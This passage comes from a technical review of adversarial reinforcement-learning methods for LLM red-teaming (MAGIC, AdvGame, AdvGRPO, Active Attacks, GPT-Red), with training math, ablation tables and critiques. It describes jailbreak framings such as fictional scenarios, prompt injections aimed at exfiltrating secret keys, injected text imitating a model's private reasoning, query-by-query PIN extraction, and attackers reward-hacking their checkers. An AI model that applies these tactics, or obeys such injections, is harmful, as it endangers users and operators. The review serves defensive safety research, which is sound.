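| PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

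MAGIC does better in every row, but its lead is much larger in the first two, where the judge also provided its training reward. Self-RedTeam trained with a different judge, so the GPT-4o results are a fairer comparison, and they still favor MAGIC. MAGIC's general ability held up well at this size. The 14-billion-parameter version lost more, with its AlpacaEval 2 win rate falling from 38% to 31%.

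The ablations show where training the attacker helps. They use the 7-billion-parameter model and add XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous.

| Training | WildJailbreak: harmful requests that succeed | WildJailbreak: benign requests answered | XSTest: benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
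| Base model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method lets through more harmful requests than the other three but refuses fewer benign ones, perhaps because an attacker that keeps learning also keeps finding benign prompts that the defender wrongly refuses. Judged only by attack success rate, training the attacker seems to make the defender worse.

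Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results levelled off, which they interpret as reaching an equilibrium. But this comparison includes only attackers from the same training run. A stricter test would freeze the final defender, train new attackers against it from several starting points, and measure how much they gain. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are a rough substitute, and their success rates of 25% and 55% suggest that the final defender was still some way from responding safely to every prompt.

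## Alternating attacker and defender training with GRPO: AdvGame, AdvGRPO and a replication

MAGIC trained its attacker and defender in turns with GRPO, and the contest between them levelled off. Another team tried GRPO in a similar game, but training fluctuated badly and they chose a different algorithm. Some of this instability comes from how GRPO turns the judge's scores into updates.

### What a group of 16 attacks teaches

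Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts to get the PIN from the bank's chatbot, and the judge scores each attempt 1 or 0. If a share $p$ of them succeed, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After GRPO's usual subtraction and division, the weight of each attack, called its advantage, is

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

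| Successes out of 16 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone success pulls as hard as the 15 failures push, so the attacker moves strongly towards whatever happened to work.

Early in training, many groups have uniform results and so teach the attacker nothing. If every attack has the same chance $p$ of success, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is

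$$1 - (1-p)^{16} - p^{16}$$

At a success rate of 1%, only 15% of groups have mixed results. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker with groups of 16 and found a success rate of about 4.2% over the first three updates. The formula gives 50% mixed groups at that rate, but only 39% were mixed, probably because some goals are harder than others. If attacks never succeeded on half the goals and succeeded 8.4% of the time on the rest, the share would be 38%. Most of the mixed groups at this stage would contain exactly one success, so a few lucky attacks largely determine the direction of the update.

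Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. For a large group, the expected update for one goal is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

This function always rises with $p$, so the attacker still does best by succeeding every time. It rises fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1, which gives extra weight to goals that the attacker almost never or almost always achieves.

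*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success in GRPO with such 0/1 rewards approaches a fixed point higher than the reference model's probability of success. It stays close to that point if sampling and optimization errors are small. The result covers the success rate under a fixed reward, which in red teaming means a frozen defender.

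It also gives no information about variety. With a frozen defender and 0/1 rewards, successful attacks at the KL-penalized optimum should keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model.

### AdvGame replaces scores with preferences

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, which updates the attacker and defender at the same time, as two separate networks. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless seed requests. On a harmful seed, it tries to get the defender to comply, while the defender tries to deflect by offering safe, related information. On a harmless seed, the attacker tries to provoke a deflection and the defender tries to comply.

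The game is deliberately not zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. A separate check rejects attacks that change the seed's meaning.

Paulus and colleagues also avoid asking the judge for a score. They argue that language models are better at choosing between two responses than at rating one on a scale, and that unreliable ratings are easier for the trained models to exploit. The attacker therefore writes two prompts for each seed, and the judge decides which one worked better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred prompt $x_w$ relative to the rejected prompt $x_l$:

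$$L = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(x_w)}{\pi_0(x_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(x_l)}{\pi_0(x_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from the KL-penalized optimum in the section on Perez and colleagues. Comparing two prompts cancels the unknown total $Z$, as in Stable-GFlowNet's pairwise loss. DPO therefore targets the same kind of optimum as a penalized policy gradient, if differences in an underlying reward explain the judge's choices. One practical difference is that the attacker can still learn from two failed attacks if one came closer to working. If neither came close, the judge's choice may be mostly noise.

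Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium because a KL penalty gives the defender exactly one best response to each prompt, and the attacker then has one best reply. The derivation assumes that the defender's best response can depend on the original seed, but the real defender sees only the attacker's rewording. If the attacker turns a request for someone's PIN and a customer's innocent question into the same text, the defender's best response depends on how often each seed leads to that text, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. The argument requires the best response not to depend on that strategy. Like the theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the argument also does not establish whether training reaches the equilibrium.

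### What went wrong with GRPO in AdvGame

For comparison, Paulus and colleagues also trained AdvGame with GRPO, using numerical scores from the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, its rewards fluctuated strongly and stayed lower than with preference training, especially for the defender. The defender's reward on validation prompts was erratic and declined, while with preference training it changed smoothly.

The table shows attack success rates against the resulting defenders on three benchmarks, and the defenders' scores on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. Each middle row is the DPO version with one part changed. "Averaged weights" means that the training samples are generated using a running average of each model's recent weights, which keeps the samples from changing abruptly.

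| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Scores in place of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

GRPO does clearly worse than the full method, but DPO loses most of its lead when the judge gives scores or when the current models generate the samples. Without averaged weights, DPO's defender is less safe than GRPO's on two of the three benchmarks. The choice of algorithm therefore can't explain the whole difference. With GRPO, averaged weights raised the attack success rate against the defender on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%, perhaps because GRPO relies more on samples from the current model.

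On Llama 3.1 8B, the GRPO defender resisted attacks better than the DPO defender but answered fewer harmless requests. It let through 1.5% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests and 0.3% of the DAN prompts, compared with 6.4% and 42.0% for the DPO defender. Before training, the model answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. The GRPO defender answered only 45.6% of them, and the DPO defender answered 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues say that their results don't show that GRPO must fail, and that better tuning or rewards might help.

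### AdvGRPO normalizes each reward separately

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed AdvGRPO to make GRPO work in this game. The method uses several reward channels, trains the attacker alone first, and then switches between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps.

GPT-4.1 is the judge. It rates the defender's response from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the attack goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attack reward is

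$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

The attacker gets no reward for an irrelevant response, however harmful or detailed. It gets 0.5, half the maximum, for a response that is relevant and fully detailed but harmless. A second channel rates whether the attacker's prompt keeps the goal, follows the strategy the attacker was given and is coherent. Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, which discourages reasoning that leads them to abandon the task.

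Adding the channels before GRPO normalizes them can discard information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show with an example of two outputs and two rewards. In one group, the better output satisfies one criterion and the other output satisfies neither, for totals of 1 and 0. In another group, the better output satisfies both, for totals of 2 and 0. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, +0.71 and −0.71, using the sample standard deviation. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them:

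$$A = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_c - \bar r_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of channel $c$. The output that satisfies both criteria now gets +1.41. A final normalization across the whole batch keeps the updates from growing as channels are added.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, without an adversary. In their mathematics experiment, GRPO's reward for correct answers began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Removing only the division by the standard deviation distinguished the two groups in the example but didn't improve training.

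Separate normalization matters for AdvGRPO because rewards in one channel may vary much less than in another. If attack rewards differ by 0.4 within a group and prompt rewards by 0.04, attack rewards account for almost all the variation in the sum. After normalization, their influence depends on the weights, which are 1.0 and 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. In a group of eight, seven scores of 0 and one of 0.05 produce the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1. Graded scores rarely tie, so more groups contribute to the update, but some may contribute because of trivial differences between failed attacks.

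### What AdvGRPO's curves and ablation show

Training the attacker alone gave large gains. With a single prompt per goal, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on unseen AdvBench goals rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. The same model with its refusals removed but no attack training reached only 22.5%, so removing refusals alone wasn't enough. A reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 0% to 79.1%. Its reasoning reward stayed near zero for about the first ten steps, then climbed quickly.

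When joint training began, this prepared attacker earned high rewards and the defender struggled. The defender then became safer and the attacker's reward fell. Both fluctuated until, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, they converged after about 500 steps, while the defender's helpfulness stayed high throughout. This is convergence of the reward, and the evidence for it is weak because joint training ran for at most 500 steps. The researchers chose the defender from when the attack reward levelled off because they feared that further training would overfit it to a narrow set of attacks.

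The next table compares AdvGame with AdvGRPO, using each paper's own measurements before and after training. Both defenders started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but in this comparison AdvGRPO's attacker has 14 billion parameters and AdvGame's has 7 billion.

| Test | AdvGame with DPO | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
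| DAN, attack success | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100.0% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their defenders with AdvGame's published results and report that theirs comply more often on XSTest. The same model scored 82.4% in one paper and 95.6% in the other before training, so most of this lead comes from differences in measurement. AdvGame's advantage on WildJailbreak and DAN is too large to attribute mostly to measurement, although different judges may account for some of it. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO's success rate on WildJailbreak was 31.7%, which suggests that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders.

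The ablation repeated each setting with three random seeds, for 300 steps.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Channels added before normalization | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Switching every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| No attacker pre-training | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

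The full method has the lowest average attack success on all three benchmarks, and its results on WildJailbreak vary least. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that without pre-training the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. That explanation fits how GRPO works, since a group whose rewards are all the same provides no learning signal, but the results come from only three seeds. If the true spread were the same with and without separate normalization, a ratio as large as 14.9 to 5.4 would arise about 12% of the time, assuming normally distributed results.

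Separate normalization probably helps the defender indirectly, through its effect on the attacker. Each of the defender's groups uses only one channel, either safety or helpfulness, so there are no channels to normalize separately within a group.

The defender's helpfulness stayed steady in every setting of the ablation, which suggests that none was unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why GRPO failed in AdvGame. The two methods also differ in their judges, their learning rates and whether they update both models at once. In the $xy$ game, simultaneous steps spiral away from the equilibrium while alternating steps circle it, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results. The ablation didn't test it because even the setting that switched every step updated one model at a time.

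### Two remedies for repetitive attacks

AdvGRPO's attacker came to use a narrow set of framings, usually presenting its request as material for a thriller or crime novel. To preserve variety, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of controlling the entropy of the attacker's next token.

They adapted Yin and colleagues' entropy bonus, applying it only to the first five tokens, which they expected to determine the attacker's strategy. The bonus was hard to tune, as entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1 but exploded at 0.15, and the text became incoherent.

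The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two kinds of update so that their effects cancel. This kept entropy steady, but the rescaling never exceeded about 12%, so there was little imbalance to correct.

To compare the remedies, the researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks per goal.

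| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| SelfBLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average semantic distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased diversity slightly but lowered attack success by about ten points. The researchers read samples and found documentaries and training courses alongside the novels, but nearly every attack still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

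Simple arithmetic helps explain why token entropy is the wrong target. If $Z$ is the strategy of a prompt $x$, the total entropy divides into

$$H(x) = H(Z) + H(x \mid Z)$$

where the last term is the variety of wording within a strategy. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1 nat per token (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) has a total of about 100 nats. Choosing evenly among seven strategies contributes only $\ln 7$, or 1.9 nats. The attacker could abandon six of the seven with almost no change in its average token entropy.

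Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the narrowing, since GRPO reinforces whatever framing works and doesn't reward finding another. Their prompt reward may also contribute because it rewards the attacker for following the strategy in its instructions, but they didn't try training with several sets of instructions. They suspect that the narrow attacks also left the defender weak against the DAN prompts, which look quite different from those attacks. Their diversity comparison doesn't include the untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the attacker lost during training.

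### A replication with criteria fixed in advance

Tava, also from Microsoft, measured that loss directly and reproduced the narrowing with a different training procedure. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker faces Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and a HarmBench classifier scores each attack 1 or 0. The attacker's only reward is this score, minus a weak KL penalty, and its instructions neither describe strategies nor give examples. The attacker is trained with GRPO, while the defender is trained with DPO to prefer short refusals to its own harmful answers, with harmless requests mixed in to discourage over-refusal.

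In each round, the attacker trains twice and the defender once. For each attacker update, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, 1,536 in all. Tava added four safeguards to keep these updates stable:

- **A constant length divisor.** Ordinary GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a token counts for less in a long failure than in a short one, and outputs tend to grow. Here the loss for every attack is divided by 300, the maximum length.
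- **Limits on the size of an update.** The attacker skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks have a nonzero advantage, and learns from at most 512.
- **A warm-up.** The learning rate rises over the first four steps of each update, because the optimizer starts afresh each time.
- **Clipping.** The loss gives no further reward for changing a token's probability by more than 20% within an update.

The main measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). Let $d_b(u)$ be the average semantic distance between the attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ updates. Then

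$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

For example, an untrained attacker might have distances of 0.30 and 0.10 on two goals. If training lowers the first to 0.15 and leaves the second unchanged, ADR is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63, which means the attacker has kept 63% of its original spread.

Before training, Tava defined a reduction in diversity as an ADR below 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below that threshold. To exclude broken attackers, Tava also required attacks for at least 90% of the goals, no more than 5% invalid attacks, and a rise of at least ten percentage points in first-attempt success. The defender had to complete at least two updates without refusing many more harmless requests. A separate rule would stop a run that had clearly degenerated.

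### Success rose while the attacks narrowed

Tava checked three runs after rounds 4, 8 and 12, using eight attacks on each of 26 goals outside the training set. First-attempt success is the share of goals for which the first attack worked against the original, frozen defender. It started at 4% in Run 1 and at zero in the other two.

| Round | Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
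| 4 | ADR | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 4 | First-attempt success | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 8 | ADR | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 8 | First-attempt success | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 12 | ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 12 | First-attempt success | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, although Run 1 missed it at round 8 only because its interval reached 0.754. Training was healthy by the usual signs. The attacker completed all 24 updates in every run, at most 2.9% of its attacks were invalid at any measurement after training began, and the share of groups with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%.

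Diversity rose at first in two of the runs. ADR reached 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 after two in Run 2. In Run 3, it started near 1 and then fell. Anyone who had stopped the first two runs after a few updates would have concluded that training made the attacks more diverse. A shift from one kind of attack to another could produce this peak. If 10% of attacks are of a new kind, two random attacks differ in kind 18% of the time. This rises to 50% when the two kinds are equally common and falls back to 18% when the new kind makes up 90%. Tava doesn't test this explanation.

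The kinds of attack did change. An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven families by their similarity to short descriptions. Requests to put the content into another form, such as a summary or list, made up 65% of the untrained attacker's successes but only 15.7% of those in the last three training updates. Hypothetical and fictional framing rose from zero to 63.2%, and AdvGRPO's attacker had also shifted in that direction. The percentages for the untrained attacker are based on only 20 successes.

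Hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes at the end of Run 1 but 32% at the end of Run 3, where contextual stories accounted for another 30%. The mixture of attack families had about as much entropy as two equally common families in Run 1 and four in Run 3, yet the two runs had almost the same ADR. ADR detects that attacks on a goal have become more alike, but it does not reliably indicate how many strategies remain.

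Part of the fall in ADR reflects length. Attacks in Runs 1 and 3 roughly doubled in length despite the constant divisor, and longer attacks tend to be closer together in the embedding space even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR at the final checks was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a fall of about 30%, compared with nearly 40% on the main measure. With this adjustment, every interval extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion, but all the intervals stayed below 1. The matching is rough because the longest category has no upper limit. Run 2 gives the best evidence that attacks narrowed beyond the effect of length, because its attacks grew by only 16%.

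### What could have caused the narrowing

Tava decided to stop after seeing that all three runs had intervals below 0.75 at update 22, and partly because of budget. Stopping based on the results can make the final intervals look more certain than they are, especially since ADR fluctuates. In Run 1 it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Every run had a long downward trend, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline. But all three runs used the same 26 goals, and Tava never scored the separate test set.

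The experiment has a single training arm, so it shows that smooth optimization and narrowing can occur together, but not why. The safeguards didn't prevent the narrowing, and we can't tell whether they affected its speed without a run that omits them.

The role of the changing defender is equally unclear. Against a frozen defender, the optimum with 0/1 rewards would preserve the untrained attacker's mixture of successful attacks on each goal. The attacker may have moved to hypothetical framing because the defender learned to refuse its earlier attacks. The move could also come from goals that the untrained attacker never achieved, or from training that reinforced the attacker's first chance successes and never came near the optimum. Training the same attacker against a frozen Phi-4-mini would show whether the narrowing requires a changing defender, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

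## Changing the defender to keep the attacker searching: Active Attacks and GPT-Red

Tava's attackers became less varied even though their defender kept changing, so a changing defender doesn't guarantee variety. Active Attacks and GPT-Red nevertheless use one to widen the search. Once the defender refuses the attacks already found, repeating them earns no reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones. Curiosity rewards have a similar effect, but they depend on a chosen measure of similarity between prompts, whereas here the defender's refusals determine which attacks stop earning reward.

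### Active Attacks restarts the attacker after each repair

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, start from the GFlowNet attacker of Lee and colleagues and divide its 5,000 training steps into five rounds. Each round but the last has the same steps:

1. The attacker trains against a frozen defender for 1,000 steps. Every prompt whose score reaches a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
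2. The defender receives each collected prompt with an instruction to refuse it. The researchers then fine-tune the defender to give those refusals without the instruction.
3. The attacker restarts from the reference model with an empty replay buffer and faces the repaired defender.

After the last round, they train one more attacker to imitate the prompts from all five rounds. They also fine-tune a defender on all of those prompts at once, so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the rounds.

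Within a round, the attacker has a fixed target, the optimum under a KL penalty, here with weight $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the reference model asks the bank's chatbot for its PIN in English 10% of the time and in French 0.1% of the time. The rest of its prompts are harmless and score 0. Each kind of attack scores 0.9 until the chatbot learns to refuse it, and 0.05 afterwards. The table shows how the target changes.

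| Defender | English attacks | French attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Refuses English attacks | 1.8% | 88.4% | 9.8% |
| Refuses both | 15.5% | 0.2% | 84.4% |

The French attack worked from the start, but it made up only 1% of the target until the chatbot learned to refuse the English one. In the last row, the attacker runs out of attacks, and its success rate collapses even if it samples perfectly, because most of what remains is harmless. A third working attack could still exist. If the reference model wrote it once in a million attempts and it also scored 0.9, it would make up less than 1% of the final target, and the attacker could easily miss it.

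An attacker that had reached its target exactly wouldn't need the restart, since it would already write French attacks ten times as often as the reference model does. The restart is useful because real attackers collapse. An attacker that writes only English attacks would get almost no reward against the repaired chatbot, so it would have little to learn from. Yun and colleagues vary the attacker, the judge, the training method and the number of rounds, but they don't test the method without restarts, so we don't know how much the restarts contribute.

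The GFlowNet theorem applies at most within a round, and no theorem covers the sequence of rounds. The process would settle once a round added nothing to the collection. That would show only that 1,000 steps of search from this reference model could find no more attacks above the threshold.

### Attacks that get past defenders trained on other attacks

Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They gave every reinforcement-learning method the same number of judge queries. For each method, they then trained a defender on 1,024 prompts from that method and tested it against attacks from all the methods. The table shows attack success averaged over the four defenders, with three runs for each. The GFlowNet baseline includes Lee and colleagues' supervised second stage.

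| Attacks used to train the defender | Success of GFlowNet attacks | Success of Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Policy gradient | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Against an untrained defender, the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeed more often than those from Active Attacks, whose advantage appears only after the defender has been trained. A defender trained to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts is still vulnerable to more than a quarter of the attacks from Active Attacks, while one trained on prompts from Active Attacks blocks nearly all attacks from both methods. This is good evidence that Active Attacks finds attacks the ordinary GFlowNet missed.

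The conference abstract of *Active Attacks* reports an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. This headline figure is harder to interpret because the two rates come from different attacks on differently trained Qwen defenders. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet attacks, and GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on Active Attacks. On the Llama defender the smaller rate is zero, so the same calculation would give an infinite gain.

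The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points across three runs, so a single run could give a very different estimate. The effect is probably real, though, because the averages for the four defenders are similar, between 24% and 31%.

Yun and colleagues took 1,024 of the collected prompts, all found against the smallest Qwen model, and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The trained models resisted between 97% and 99% of a mixture of attacks from all the methods. When trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts instead, eight of the nine resisted between 56% and 91%.

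Repairing the defender took 1 hour and 18 minutes, which added only 5.76% to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the attacker.

A defence rate near 100% can also come from refusing too much. The trained Qwen defender kept its scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of them measures refusals of harmless requests. The fine-tuning procedure pairs every prompt with a refusal, and the paper mentions no harmless examples to balance them. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both reported how often their defenders answered benign requests. Without a similar figure here, we can't tell how much of the protection comes from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

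### Six hazard categories out of eleven

Llama Guard 2 sorts harmful content into 11 categories. In Yun and colleagues' examples, the ordinary GFlowNet generated only prompts about invading people's privacy, mostly by finding out where someone lives. The policy-gradient and novelty-seeking attackers generated only prompts about breaking into or disrupting computer networks. Active Attacks generated prompts in six categories.

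Coverage of six categories slightly overstates the range of failures. One category is specialized advice, and its example is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus. The excerpt of the defender's reply recommends an antitoxin, which is standard treatment. The judge counted this harmless exchange as a failure, and the attacker was credited with a new kind of attack.

To measure variety across categories, Yun and colleagues give two prompts a distance of 0 if they fall into the same category and 1 if they don't. If a share $p_k$ of the prompts falls into category $k$, the average distance over a large sample is

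$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Six equally common categories would score 0.83. New wording within a category can't raise this score, though it can raise the average distance between embeddings. But the measure counts harmless prompts as a twelfth category, so failed attacks can raise the score. An attacker that always succeeds with privacy attacks scores 0, while one that writes the same attacks and fails 30% of the time scores 0.42. Yun and colleagues plot the measure against the success rate, which makes this problem easier to spot.

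Diversity rose from round to round and levelled off after the fifth. Active Attacks concludes that repairing the defender a few times is enough to cover the kinds of attack. But five of the eleven categories were still empty. The defender may have been safe in those categories, or the attacker may have been unable to reach them from its reference model, and diversity would level off in either case.

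### The self-play loop behind GPT-Red

GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea with frontier models. It mostly writes prompt injections, both indirect ones, which the defender comes across in material such as emails and files, and direct ones, in which a user tries to override instructions that have priority over the user's own. Wallace and colleagues describe a training loop with seven steps:

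1. The system draws an environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a population.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
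5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its work from that point.
6. The system computes a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks stop the attacker from winning by changing things a real outsider couldn't change. The attacker may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the user's standing instructions to the agent. In the environments for harmful requests, the checks also reject an attack that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for a translation. Wallace and colleagues say they inspected the checks and found them highly effective, but they don't give an error rate.

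Some of the attackers' successes still look like reward hacking. In one example, the defender's instructions prohibit Unicode symbols, and the attacker prompts it to reply in Chinese. The checking program counts the reply as a violation, although few people would call it a security failure. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks. A defender trained on them may learn to satisfy the checking program without becoming harder to attack.

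Usually, the attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If an injection confuses the defender so badly that it neither reveals the PIN nor completes a booking, both sides go unrewarded. This means the game isn't zero-sum, so the zero-sum guarantee for averages of past models doesn't apply.

### Learning from one query before making the next

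A tool lets GPT-Red test a draft attack, read what the defender did with it and revise. To measure the value of this feedback, Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries, either as independent attempts or in sequence. The share of problems solved at least once rose with the number of queries under both methods. It was higher for sequential queries than for the same number of independent ones, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased.

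Fourteen random guesses at the bank's four-digit PIN have about a 0.14% chance of including the right one. If each reply instead reveals which half of the remaining candidates contains the PIN, fourteen replies are always enough, because $2^{14}$ is greater than 10,000. GPT-Red learned a search of this general kind, and Wallace and colleagues show it narrowing down a secret PIN through successive queries.

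A trained attacker with this tool can converge on a fixed procedure and still write different attacks, because the procedure responds to what each defender does.

### Why several defenders encourage variety

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, especially if each was robust to different attacks. A short calculation shows why. Let $R_j(x)$ be the reward of attack $x$ against defender $j$, for $K$ defenders. Then

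$$\max_x \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K R_j(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K \max_x R_j(x)$$

The left side is the best average reward from using one attack on every defender, and the right side is the best from choosing an attack for each defender. With one defender, the two are equal and the attacker gains nothing from a second strategy. Suppose instead there are three chatbots, one that reveals its PIN only in English, one only in French and one only in German. A single attack gets an average reward of 1/3, while an attacker that tests each chatbot first can get 1.

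The advantage disappears if all three chatbots also reveal the PIN in Spanish, because an attacker that always writes Spanish then earns 1 as well. Using several defenders therefore encourages variety only if they don't share a weakness. Even without a shared weakness, an attacker can earn the maximum with one attack per defender and goal, so finding any other failures a defender may have would not increase its reward.

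Wallace and colleagues tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks found against each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its strategy. That is plausible, but transfer can fail for other reasons. One strategy applied with varying force would also succeed against a weak defender and fail against a strong one. An attack that works half the time may fail on a retest by chance. A better test would be to sort the attacks by strategy and compare them with attacks from a run against one defender.

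### How much the training curves show

Wallace and colleagues call their self-play training "healthy and stable". They base this mainly on controlled experiments with direct injections. In these experiments, the attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 series model.

In these experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override the defender's instructions. Later it began to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the injected instructions for part of that reasoning.

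Dips and recoveries alone could also come from two models cycling between the same strategies, like the chatbot that guards only one language at a time. Wallace and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost monotonically better against every defender from the run. In a simple cycle between English and French, an attacker from two phases later would be no better than before. This comparison is therefore the strongest evidence that the attacker kept improving and didn't forget old attacks.

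The defender improved too. On separate tests of direct injections, its resistance rose almost steadily and ended higher than when the attacker was frozen, with or without the query tool. Wallace and colleagues also report that attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn worked mainly against that defender and were more prone to mode collapse, but they don't show the data.

These results support the claim for these experiments, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-Red itself, which started from GPT-5.5 and trained on a much wider range of tasks. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so we can't tell whether another run would have been equally stable. They also don't quantify how often or how severely the single-defender runs collapsed. AdvGame's unstable GRPO runs used one defender and far less computing power, and nobody outside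 OpenAI has tested which difference matters. There is also no theorem showing that the procedure converges.

### A stronger defender or an exhausted attacker

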